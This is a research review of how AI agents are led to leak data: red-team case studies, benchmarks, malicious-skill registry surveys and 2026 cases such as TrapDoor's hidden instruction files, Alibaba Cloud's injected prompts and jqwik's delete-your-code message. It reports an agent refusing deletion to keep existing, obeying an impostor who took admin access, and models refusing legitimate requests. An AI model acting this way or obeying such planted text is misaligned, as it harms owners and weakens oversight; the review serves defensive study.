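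The researcher didn't pose as the owner in either case. The agents disclosed the emails because they didn't check what he was entitled to see, and urgency may have made them less likely to check.

In a separate test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing a Discord display name. Ash noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the same false name. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and hand over administrative access. The test ended in a takeover rather than a data leak, though an impostor with that much control could presumably ask for data next.

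In a different impersonation attempt, an email to Doug and Mira claimed that their owner's accounts had been stolen and that the sender was the real owner. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, which the email had said was under an impostor's control. This check would have failed if the warning had been true.

The agents refused other requests too. One wouldn't pass on hidden instructions to other agents, despite encoded text, false system settings and claims of special authority. Another refused to forge an email sender's address, even after a researcher flattered its technical skill. Jarvis wouldn't alter stored emails, even for the person it had just disclosed them to. But refusing didn't always protect information. Doug became suspicious and declined to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's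 private email address in the process.

One case did involve the agent's own continuity. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them used Ash's admission of fault to demand increasingly large concessions. Ash showed him the document and removed names from its memory, but refused to show him the full memory file. It also refused to delete the file, saying this would end its existence as "a coherent agent". But Ash did delete its memory when someone it took for its owner, Chris, gave the order, so its concern for continuity may have counted for less than the owner's apparent authority.

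### What a red-teaming case study can establish

A red-teaming case study can prove that a failure is possible, since one successful leak refutes the claim that an agent always protects its owner's email. Shapira and colleagues state that this was their aim and that they did not try to estimate failure rates. Several people tried to impersonate an owner before someone found that it worked in a new channel, and the researchers did not document every failed attempt. A percentage calculated from the published successes and refusals would therefore be meaningless.

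The case studies also can't show which part of an approach worked. Before Ash released the emails, it had faced a genuine technical fault, an accusation, a deadline and a detailed technical request, and nobody repeated the conversation without, say, the deadline. The difference between Ash and the Claude agents can't show that one model is better at detecting impostors, because each faced a different deception.

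*MemArena* (2026) added false claims of identity or permission to 73 requests that an assistant should refuse. In one version, the person asking claimed to be the owner, and in the other, to have the owner's permission. The claims had no measurable effect on the two small models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, because both already disclosed so much without them. Measuring the effect of impersonation requires a model that usually keeps the data private.

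*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) measures a related problem, how often agents stay loyal under pressure. In its benchmark, an agent represents one person in a conversation with another. For example, it may represent a car seller while the buyer tries to learn the seller's lowest price. The other party may probe, flatter or invent a deadline. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers, so the company has an interest in the subject.

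Nine of the 13 models failed less than 20% of the main tests. Together, those nine leaked private facts in 12% of the main tests and 18% of a fresh set. Three other models leaked in 3% or less of each set, but they failed more than half the main tests, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, including some from the person they represented. A loyalty prompt and extra training changed the balance between leaks and refusals, but neither removed both problems. Li and Shi measured how well agents stay loyal overall. They didn't test flattery, urgency and other tactics separately, so their results can't be used to determine which is most dangerous.

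### Appeals to independence, conscience or continuity

A literature search found no experiment that changes only an appeal to the agent's independence, conscience or continuity and then measures whether it discloses data. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. Much of the support for the claim that a package can talk an agent into leaking data by appealing to its sense of self would have to come from such an experiment. The question matters in practice because skills such as ClawSwarm and the Church of Molt address the agent as a possible member of a group.

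The nearest experiments each measured something slightly different from data leaks. AE Studio tested a threat of replacement, which concerned the agent's continuity, but counted untrusted scripts. TRAP included appeals to group unity but counted clicks.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, did measure disclosure, but they varied the recipient's identity. They gave four models private records and requests for information, and described the recipient as either a person or an AI agent. In plain-text replies, the share that leaked personal data rose from 83.3% for a human recipient to 94.8% for an AI recipient. When the models replied in JSON, a structured data format, the rates were almost equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%. These rates are high because the requests were deliberately difficult. In an ordinary test, only 12% of replies leaked data.

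A follow-up with GPT-4o suggests that the effect may come mostly from a technical setting rather than from the recipient being an AI. The model disclosed an average of 4.2 private fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent, and the gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 70B found no significant effect. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

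Telling a model that it belongs to a group can change its answers a little. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) added a sentence about group membership to the instructions of 12 openly available models, then showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 17.4% when the models were told that they and the other participants were AI assistants. An arbitrary label had nearly as much effect, with a rate of 16.4% when the models were told that everyone belonged to a "blue" group.

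Most of this effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering, as many agents do. Adopting a wrong answer to a test question is also a much smaller concession than sending out an owner's files. But neither Soffer and colleagues nor El Yagoubi and colleagues tested models with a stored identity file, so an agent whose SOUL.md already describes it as independent could still respond more strongly.

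## Surveys of malicious skills in public registries

Experiments show what a skill's text can make an agent do, but not how often attackers publish such text. In 2026, several teams searched public registries for malicious skills. Most of the skills they confirmed as malicious contained ordinary malware or led the agent to it. Few seem to have relied on text alone to make an agent disclose data, although the search methods were better at finding malware than persuasion.

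### The 157 confirmed skills

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that indexed skills stored on GitHub without vetting them. (The study of payload-less skills is a separate paper, by Liu, Hu and colleagues.) A skill counted as malicious if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or injecting instructions to get around safety controls, and its construction suggested that the harm was intended.

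The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading access keys or running a downloaded script. They also had GPT-5.2 check the written instructions for attempts to override the user or steer the agent. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded its network traffic and file changes. Of these, 762 showed a warning sign, such as sending a fake credential to an outside server. Two researchers then independently compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do. They confirmed a skill only if both thought it at least probably malicious, which left 157, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the rejected skills were legitimate tools with sensitive functions, such as password managers.

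The sites later removed all 157 listings. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a site has little reason to keep a listing that researchers have reported as malicious.

Within the 157 skills, the researchers recorded 632 instances of 13 attack techniques.

| Technique | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Running remote scripts | 159 | 25.2% |
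| Manipulating the agent's behaviour | 119 | 18.8% |
| Harvesting credentials | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
| Overriding instructions | 39 | 6.2% |
| Leaking context or other data | 35 | 5.5% |
| Hiding instructions | 16 | 2.5% |
| Six other techniques | 66 | 10.4% |

The percentages are shares of technique instances, not of skills. A skill could contain several techniques, or the same one more than once. Remote scripts made up a quarter of the instances but appeared in 118 skills (75%). Instruction overrides made up 6.2% of the instances and appeared in 24 skills (15%). The 18.8% figure for manipulating the agent's behaviour is therefore not the share of malicious skills that did so.

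The percentages also depend heavily on one publisher, who was responsible for 85 of the skills and 370 of the instances. The publisher reused one template to impersonate 85 brands. In the text, the publisher assured users that their credentials would stay private, but the installation step ran a script from the attacker's server.

### Text-based attacks among the 157

Liu and colleagues classify four techniques as attacks through instructions: manipulating behaviour, overriding instructions, hiding instructions and leaking context. Together these account for 33.1% of the instances. This is probably the study's best upper estimate of persuasion, but a loose one, because the leaked-context category includes data sent by code and the other three include plain commands.

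SKILL.md files contained 532 instances, or 84.2% of the total. The four instruction techniques accounted for only 209 instances across all files, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md were something other than persuasion, such as a command to download a program.

The attacks also fell into two fairly distinct groups. Liu and colleagues call the first group, of 110 skills, Data Thieves. These contained remote scripts but made no attempt to override instructions. Another 16, the Agent Hijackers, tried to override instructions without using remote scripts. The hijackers were much less likely to send data out, and the researchers conclude that the attackers behind them wanted control of the agent more than data. The skills that depended most on text were therefore not the main source of leaks.

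One exception, an email skill, told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages without asking or telling the user. This is voluntary disclosure, but the skill's instructions were mostly orders and demands for secrecy, with little justification. Another skill used more persuasive framing, presenting its overrides as a way to make AI truthful, but its reported purpose was to control the agent's behaviour rather than obtain data.

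### Careless and malicious credential leaks

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) examined how skills expose passwords, access keys and similar secrets. All seven people who wrote the 157-skill study also worked on this one, so the two are not fully independent. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP in February.

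The researchers first searched for code and text that handled credentials, then ran 3,156 skills with Claude Code. Each skill had access to fake credentials with a unique marker, so the researchers could trace any leak to its source. They ran every skill three times on a normal task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the content it read. Three reviewers then decided whether each leak was legitimate, careless or deliberate. They accepted transfers that the skill declared and needed, since a skill has to send a credential to log in to a service.

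Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious, so counting all 520 would overstate the number of attacks about sixfold.

The most common careless mistake was leaving in a debugging line that prints a credential. Program output enters the agent's context window, so an attacker's text could later get the agent to reveal the credential. In 237 of the careless skills, leaks appeared mainly in the tests with hostile instructions. These skills contained no attack themselves but made attacks from elsewhere more damaging.

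Among the 83 malicious skills, 55 used remote attacks such as installing a backdoor. A smaller category of 16 skills included credential theft through social engineering and direct theft by code. Across all 520 leaking skills, only 16 (3.1%) leaked through written instructions alone. In another 397, the leak depended on both text and code. For example, one malicious skill advertised weather forecasts while its code sent the user's credential file to an outside address.

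### Vendor research by Unit 42 and Zenity

Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that ClawHub's checks had not blocked between February and May 2026. It reported five, which OpenClaw then deleted. Unit 42 was searching for notable cases, so its results can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against these threats.

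Three of the five skills delivered or tried to deliver software that steals data from Macs. One hid its payload in a file padded with 22 MB of meaningless characters, which made the file so large that many scanners would skip it.

The other two used the agent's normal behaviour for financial gain. One, a financial advice skill, made the agent fetch a list of products from the publisher's server before answering any question, then recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The second directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate a token's price. Both show that a skill's text can redirect an agent without conventional malware, but neither was designed to leak private data.

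Zenity (2026) announced in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries by running them with a live agent and recording what happened. In more than 30% of the dangerous skills, the text led Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run the attacker's files. One skill told the agent to change its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Zenity published these results while launching a free scanning service. Its count of "dozens" is too vague to support an estimate of prevalence.

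A campaign that Zenity found on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel, is closer to voluntary disclosure because the agent was supposed to do the stealing itself. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers copied real skills under similar names, waited for the copies to gain users, and then added instructions for the agent to find access keys and database logins and send them to the attackers' servers. The article doesn't describe how the instructions justified the request, so it is unclear whether the attackers tried to persuade the agent or simply gave it orders.

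### How much was persuasion

*MalSkillBench*, by Guo and colleagues, gives the clearest comparison, with 703 malicious skills. Of the skills taken from public sites, 86.6% delivered malware and 81% came from two accounts. Only 12 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent's goals, identity or instructions, a category broader than persuasion aimed at leaking data.

By contrast, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, from Snyk, another security vendor, says that many malicious skills rely on prompt injection and not only on traditional malware. The disagreement is partly about labels. The most common attack among the 703 skills is the false prerequisite, which Guo and colleagues elsewhere use as their example of prompt injection. In this survey they classify it as impersonating a dependency and report almost no prompt injection. Counting every false prerequisite as prompt injection would make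 prompt injection the dominant attack. Under either label these are mixed attacks, because malware carries out the theft.

The way registries label skills may also hide persuasive attacks. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which supplies one of the scanners. NVIDIA's scanner examines what a skill's instructions tell the agent to do. It flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub's automated review labelled suspicious, but only 6.8% of those labelled malicious. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8% of the malicious group. A skill that is dangerous because of its wording is therefore more likely to be labelled suspicious, along with thousands of others, than malicious.

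None of these surveys counted skills that use persuasive framing to obtain private data. Skills such as ClawSwarm, which invite the agent to join an outside network, could fall under several existing categories or none.

### Why the counts differ

The totals vary widely across three further surveys. The vendor Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in early 2026, and human reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76. Zhao and colleagues examined an April snapshot of ClawHub and confirmed 627 malicious skills, concentrated among a few publishers. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports figures from the antivirus vendor ESET for the first half of the year.

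| Survey | Registry and date | Skills examined | Flagged or shortlisted | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | ClawHub, early 2026 | 3,984 | 534 | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 (0.16%) |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP sample, February | 17,022 | 3,156 | 83 (0.49%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, April | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 (0.95%) |
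| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May | 67,453 | 25,504 | 206 (0.31%), by automated review |
| ESET | First half of 2026 | about 900,000 | about 25,000 | more than 3,000 (0.3%) |

The largest differences between surveys come from confusing flagged skills with malicious ones. In May, ClawHub's automated review rated 38% of its skills suspicious, but only 0.31% were malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that ClawHub's own scanner flagged 41.9% of its skills, whereas a Cisco scanner flagged 16.7%. The paper also compares five tools on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Because malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms.

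Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 skills that two tools had flagged and compared each with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage covers only flagged skills in projects with enough context to check, and it excludes ClawHub, so it is not an estimate for registries as a whole.

Even manually reviewed counts depend on how a study defines a leak. Chen and colleagues found 352 skills in their sample that exposed information through printed output and similar channels. Li and colleagues searched all of ClawHub, which was almost three times as large as that sample, and confirmed only 22 credential leaks through printed output. They counted a case only if a real secret value reached the output, excluding variable names and partly hidden values. The two teams also studied different registries, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole gap.

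A survey's date can greatly affect its results because registries change quickly. By 15 July, Zhao and colleagues could still identify only 23 of the 627 malicious skills from the April snapshot. A July survey could therefore have found a much cleaner registry even if attackers were publishing as often as before. Earlier in the year, counts of one wave of attacks on ClawHub rose as the registry grew. According to Koc and colleagues, the security vendor Koi first reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the total to 824.

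Copies also complicate the counts. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 GitHub repositories, under 15 different skill names. A survey could count this as one attack, 15 skills or 330 files. Similarly, a few publishers who upload many skills can change a registry's percentage of malicious skills.

### What the surveys miss

A skill that looks legitimate is hard to find by any of these methods. In the 157-skill study, the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched none of their suspicious patterns, and the invoice skill from the earlier example might have matched none either. Comparing the skill with its repository wouldn't necessarily help, because the attacker could describe the remote service in the project's documentation. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a convincing repository.

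Human reviewers find problems in skills that scanners pass. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people review 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting the sample, they estimated that 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged raised a concern. They counted any clear issue that deserved human review, so this is not a rate of malicious skills. The estimate also applies only to a pool of 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to the registry's records.

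Running a skill reveals more than reading it, but only if the harmful behaviour occurs during the test. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious. They judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated within the time limit and that 1.9%, or about eight, were attacks they had missed. If 1.9% of all 4,130 were attacks, they missed roughly 80 malicious skills, about half as many as the 157 they found. They therefore describe 157 as a lower bound.

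A skill can also change after a survey. The skills.sh attackers published harmless versions first, and the publisher of the financial advice skill could change its recommendations without editing the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to abandoned GitHub repositories. An attacker could have registered the old account names and replaced the contents. Surveys of public registries also exclude skills that companies keep private or people share directly.

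### Downloads and victims

The skills.sh campaign involved a family of skills with more than 1.7 million installs, and Zenity reported a separate malicious skill with more than 250,000. Neither number counts victims, and The Next Web notes that the larger one counts total downloads rather than different people. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the skills.sh campaign also took credentials from the automated machines that developers use to build and test software. Such a machine may install the same skill many times.

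Some users probably downloaded the skills while they were still harmless, though these users could have received a malicious update later. Installation counts also don't measure how often an agent loaded a malicious version and followed its instructions.

The counts can also be too low. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install counters out of part of their analysis because the counters under-report use, and a registry's total may not include copies taken directly from GitHub. The share of malicious skills does not show how many people are at risk. The most popular 10% of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads, while the median skill had only 515, so one malicious skill near the top could reach more people than hundreds of rarely installed ones.

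## Reported cases of packages and services that address the agent

Registry surveys count malicious skills but reveal little about how a text's writer expected an agent to respond. Seven cases from 2026 give more detail. Some involve skills or code libraries, and others involve a cloud service or web page whose text reaches the agent while it works. The aims of the people responsible included theft, protest, recruitment, abuse control and research.

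| Case | Where the agent met the text | What the text sought | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSwarm | Skills on ClawHub | Registration with an outside server and regular check-ins | Thousands of downloads, but no count of agents that joined |
| Church of Molt | A skill on ClawHub | A name, a verse and changes to the identity file | What the script does, but not how many agents ran it |
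| TrapDoor | Hidden text in instruction files | A search for passwords and keys | Theft by ordinary malware; theft by an assistant is unproven |
| Downloads folder | A file named AGENTS.md | Running malware | One security company's finding |
| Alibaba Cloud | Error responses from the service | Details of the user, the computer and the agent | The company admitted sending the prompts; no evidence that an agent answered |
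| jqwik | Output from a code-testing library | Deletion of tests and code | The author admitted it; some agents ignored the message |
| Monperrus's field test | Invisible text on web pages | The agent's own name | No request followed the whole instruction |

None of the reports shows that an agent leaked private data because a text persuaded it.

### ClawSwarm and Agent Autonomy

ClawSwarm was a set of about 30 ClawHub skills with roughly 9,800 downloads in total. The skills had agents register with an outside server, report their capabilities and create keys for cryptocurrency wallets. They came closer than most packages to appealing to an agent's identity, because they treated the agent as a potential member of a network.

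A listing on ClawKit, a site that catalogues agent skills, describes what an agent gains by joining the service: an identity that lasts between sessions and builds a reputation, channels for coordinating with other agents, a social feed, a place to store memories, and paid tasks. Some of these are practical. An agent starts a session knowing little beyond what its stored files contain, so a lasting memory could help with its owner's work, and the owner might also welcome the payments. An agent could therefore join for its owner's benefit even if it didn't value its own independence.

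Registration sends the agent's name, a description and a list of capabilities. According to ClawHub's *ClawSwarm*, an automated audit, the script takes the name from local files and computer details, so the submission might help an outsider identify the machine or its owner. The server returns a secret, which the script saves. All of this is less sensitive than the customer records in the invoice example.

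The greater risk comes after registration. The skill tells the agent to fetch a personalised briefing from the server every 30 minutes and follow it. The operator can change the briefing at any time and send different instructions to different agents, so someone who reads the skill can't see everything it may lead an agent to do. The audit treats the promised earnings and reputation as social engineering. The skill uses them to recruit the agent, then presents following the briefings as the way to stay active and keep earning. But the audit also notes that the skill is open about connecting agents to an outside network, and the audit reports no briefing that asked for private data.

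Another skill in the set, Agent Autonomy, has the name that best fits an appeal to independence. ClawHub's *Agent Autonomy* (2026) describes the skill as offering persistent memory, identity, a network and self-improvement. "Autonomy" seems to refer mostly to these features. The skill tells the agent to keep files that preserve its identity and memory, register with the same server as the main skill, and check in regularly. The review mentions no argument that an agent should defy its owner or share the owner's secrets.

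The main skill includes a registration script, but Agent Autonomy contains only instructions, so the agent would have to compose and send the registration with its own tools. This may therefore be a case of voluntary disclosure through text alone. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, rated the skill suspicious with medium confidence in March 2026. The review raised concerns about the unvetted server and what the regular check-ins might reveal, but also found that the skill requested no credentials and broadly matched its description.

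There is no proof that the operator was malicious. They may have wanted to build a community of agents, to gain control over other people's machines, or both. All 65 antivirus vendors in the audit rated the main skill clean, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because an instruction to obey a website isn't malware in the usual sense. OpenClaw and VirusTotal both label the skill "suspicious" on its ClawHub listing, but the labels don't establish what its author intended.

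The 9,800 downloads don't show how many agents complied. The same listing shows 450 downloads and two apparent install counts, "current" and "all-time", both zero. A similar skill from another publisher promises agents passive income for helping each other promote YouTube channels. Its ClawHub page, *The Swarm*, shows about 1,200 downloads and apparently one install. Scanners, researchers and sites that copy the registry can download a skill without giving it to a working agent. The install counts may be too low, though, since Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's counters under-report use.

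Even a list of registered agents would not show why they joined. Someone who installs a skill for joining a network may well tell the agent to join. The agent would then be carrying out its owner's request, and the promises of identity and reputation may have had no effect.

### The Church of Molt

The Church of Molt is a ClawHub skill that invites an agent to join a group styled as a religion. The invitation appeals to membership and belief rather than to the needs of a task. The agent supplies a name and a verse for the group's scripture, and a script submits them to the group's website. The script also adds the church's tenets to SOUL.md, creating the file if necessary, and writes a second file to the agent's memory folder.

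ClawHub's *Church of Molt* (2026), an audit dated 10 May, concludes that the skill mostly does what it claims. The scanner read the files without running them, so the audit describes what the script would do, not what any agent did. The script submits little private data: the agent's name, a verse and a stock description of the agent as a believer. The website returns an access key, which the script stores on the computer so the agent can submit more verses. Anyone who can read the key could post as that agent.

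The change to SOUL.md matters more than the verse because the church's identity could influence later sessions, even if the owner wanted only brief entertainment. The experiments on stored identity involved a different kind of edit, and the audits don't cover whether the church's tenets make an agent more likely to disclose anything.

A later audit on ClawHub's *Church of Molt* page is more critical of how the skill obtains consent. It found that the script searches IDENTITY.md and SOUL.md for the agent's name, then sends it out without first asking the owner. It also found that the skill gives too little warning about the stored key and the changes to local files, while the May audit accepted that the skill disclosed the key. One of the phrases that trigger a ritual response is ordinary enough to say by accident. All 66 antivirus vendors rated the skill clean.

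These findings suggest inadequate notice but don't establish theft or malicious intent. Some owners might be happy for an agent to publish a verse, but fewer would expect a lasting change to its identity file. If this is an attack at all, it is closer to a mixed attack than to pure persuasion. The text invites the agent to join, but once the agent runs the script, code collects the name, sends the submission and edits the files.

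Neither audit reports how many agents joined or who decided that they should. An agent might join because its owner asked, because the religious text influenced it, or because running the supplied script looked like the normal way to use the skill. The entry on the church's website would be the same in all three cases.

### TrapDoor

The TrapDoor campaign combined ordinary credential theft with attempts to make coding assistants search for secrets. *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign*, a report by the security vendor Phoenix Security, dates the campaign's start to 19 May 2026. It lists 34 malicious packages, in 384 versions, on npm, PyPI and Crates.io (the registry for the Rust programming language). Many posed as security tools for cryptocurrency developers or as utilities for AI developers.

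The main npm payload, which needed no language model, ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It looked for login keys, cloud credentials, browser profiles and cryptocurrency wallets, then contacted Amazon's and GitHub's services to check which of the stolen credentials worked.

The payload also planted instruction files for two coding assistants, .cursorrules for Cursor and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Developers normally use these files to explain a project's conventions, and the assistants load them as guidance. The attackers hid their instructions in zero-width characters, so the text looks blank or harmless in an ordinary editor but still reaches the model. According to Phoenix Security, the instructions direct the assistant to run a supposed security scan that finds local secrets and sends them out.

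The attackers therefore presented credential theft as part of the assistant's work. Phoenix Security describes a document on their website that pairs the theft with innocent-sounding jobs, such as wallet safety checks, cloud configuration checks and repository reviews. Zenity had used a similar disguise in its Cursor demonstration. The document is good evidence of what the attackers thought would work, but it doesn't show that the disguise worked on any assistant.

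The attackers also tried a method that didn't need a malicious package. They proposed adding instruction files with hidden text to six open-source AI projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and OpenHands, and described the files as documentation of development standards. If a project had accepted one, anyone who copied the project and opened it with a coding assistant could have exposed the assistant to the hidden text. GitHub warned that the files contained hidden characters. Phoenix Security describes what could happen if a project accepted a file but doesn't report that any did.

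The evidence for theft by ordinary code is much stronger than the evidence for theft by assistants. Phoenix Security credits the discovery to Socket, another security vendor, and says Socket's analysis of the payload confirmed several elements of the attackers' document, including file searches, disguised wording aimed at AI and planted .cursorrules files. The confirmed elements don't include an assistant completing the scan. Phoenix Security describes that final step as fact but provides no session log, test result or victim's account to support it.

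A confirmed theft on an infected machine wouldn't show that the assistant leaked the secrets either, because the code had already searched for the same secrets and had installed scheduled jobs and other ways to run again later. An investigator would have to distinguish all of this from the assistant's actions. Better evidence would be a log of the assistant reading the instruction file and sending the secrets, from a developer who had received only that file.

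### The file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, the company Forever Security found an instruction file named AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder. Like CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md file normally tells a coding agent how to work on a project. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the file's effect to agents' readiness to read anything with that name.

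A Downloads folder is an unusual place for the file. In a software project, the file usually comes from the people who maintain the code, so an agent has some reason to follow it. A Downloads folder contains whatever the user's browser has saved, from many sources. An agent that trusts a file based on its name would trust a stranger's text as much as a maintainer's.

This attack combines persuasion with malware, which does the final harm. A search found no independent account of the case, so the author's identity, the number of victims and any loss of data remain unconfirmed.

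Some attacks hidden among an AI tool's files don't depend on the model. Google Cloud describes a malicious tasks.json file in the Cursor folder of a supposed coding challenge. When someone opens the project, the code editor itself processes the file, which leads to outside code being downloaded and run. A model with perfect judgement about AGENTS.md would not have prevented this. Security products failed to detect the file for several days, and an analyst at Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, later verified that it was malicious.

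### Alibaba Cloud's prompts

Alibaba Cloud made the clearest admission in any of these cases. At the start of December 2026, a developer reported that the company's official command-line tool had returned instructions meant for his AI agent. After the agent had spent about an hour making ordinary queries about storage, virtual machines, databases and billing, several services began to return errors, some containing more than 7,000 bytes of English text.

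The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) summarises what the text asked the agent to send:

- the computer's login name and the email address in the developer's Git settings (Git is a program that tracks changes to code)
- the computer's public internet address and, where relevant, details of its cloud provider
- which agent and model the developer was using, according to settings stored on the computer
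- a link to the repository that held the project's code
- the job the agent was doing, the rules it had to follow and the tools it could use

The text presented the disclosure as an identity check, claiming that an intermediary needed information about the client before it could process the request. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the text included a threat to refuse agents that didn't comply and a promise to give those that did a code to unlock further requests. An agent trying to finish a cloud query could easily mistake the disclosure for a necessary step, although the developer pointed out that his queries needed none of the information.

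The developer sent nothing and never contacted the address in the text. He then checked where the text came from. The server had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his computer had no extra certificate that would have let an outsider alter the traffic. He got the same response from a different program, but only when it sent the exact label that the official tool uses to identify itself. These checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own service, not from an infected copy of the tool. However, he ran them only on his own computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

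Alibaba Cloud confirmed the main point in a statement on Weibo on 2 December. It said frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure meant to distinguish suspicious automation from normal use. The company said it would use any data collected only for security. It promised to apply such measures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

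That explanation doesn't account for why the developer could produce the response with a single request, when a high rate of calls was supposed to trigger it. Cornelißen notes that this worked even without an access key. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use might have had a lasting effect on his setup, but nobody has established this. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received data from any agent.

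The text may not have originated with Alibaba Cloud. About 40 minutes before the developer's queries began to fail, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published a text with the same error code and demand for information. According to Cornelißen, Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a website in a private bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. Alibaba Cloud and the website's operator might use the same anti-abuse product, or one might have copied the other, but no one has confirmed a connection.

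Alibaba Cloud had a less intrusive way to recognise some agents. *AI Mode* describes a setting in the company's command-line tool that labels each request as coming from an AI agent, which helps the company troubleshoot problems and count calls. Someone abusing the service would be unlikely to switch it on, which may explain why the company wanted another test. But the prompt had a similar weakness, because an attacker could tell an agent to refuse or to give false answers. Ordinary customers' agents would be the most likely to obey the prompt and answer honestly.

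Cornelißen argues that the company's motive makes little difference, since the user never approved the transfer and can't check what happens to the data. This is persuasive about consent, but motive still matters for judging the likely harm, because a stolen password and a login name held for abuse detection create different risks. The case also suggests that dealing only with known services isn't enough to keep an agent safe, since the sender was genuine, the user had chosen to do business with it, and the data would have gone to the sender's own domain.

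### jqwik's message to coding agents

jqwik is a library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026, its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0, which printed a message to coding agents whenever someone ran the tests. The message told agents to abandon their earlier instructions and delete jqwik's tests and code. It gave no reason, asked for no data and sent nothing anywhere. The case therefore involves an injected command but neither persuasive framing nor disclosure.

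The message reached agents through test output. Coding agents often run a project's tests and read the output to find out what went wrong. Control characters erased the message from a developer's screen almost at once, but it remained in the raw output captured by an agent or a log.

Link explains his reasons in *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026). He had banned AI-generated contributions in 2023 and later added a file to the project stating his opposition to AI. He regarded the printed message as an irritant for people who used the library through agents. He says that he hid it on screen only because he didn't want to see it himself, and that the change was never secret. The code was public from 23 May, the release notes and user guide warned against using the library with AI coding agents, and he drew attention to the change on social media.

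The vendor Snyk disputes part of this account and says the release notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour. Both statements could be true, since a warning not to use agents doesn't disclose that the library will order an agent to delete code. Two days after the release, a user reported the message on the project's public issue page. Snyk says the user had noticed a strange line in a test log and then examined the compiled program to confirm where it came from.

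The practical damage seems to have been small. According to a summary of Snyk's analysis (Vermeer, *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding*), some agents detected the message and ignored it. An undisguised order to discard earlier instructions and destroy code is obviously suspicious, and such commands have also worked poorly in experiments. The case does not show whether the same agents would have refused a plausible request for data in the same test output.

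The case is unusual because the author is known and has explained his intentions. He was also the library's legitimate maintainer, so checking who published the release would not have warned anyone.

### An 11-day test on a personal website

The software researcher Martin Monperrus tested whether visiting agents would obey text on his website (*Prompt Injection Experiment*, 2026). From 12 to 23 April, his pages carried instructions in tiny white letters that human readers wouldn't see. Each page showed one of three versions, chosen at random. One imitated the formats that models use to call tools, another imitated a system message, and the third said in ordinary language that agents needed to make a request to get the author's full profile.

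All three versions told the agent to visit a logging address and include its own name and a code identifying the version. Monperrus counted full compliance only if one request contained both. The name had almost no value as private data, but supplying it would show that a visitor had understood the instruction and filled in the missing information.

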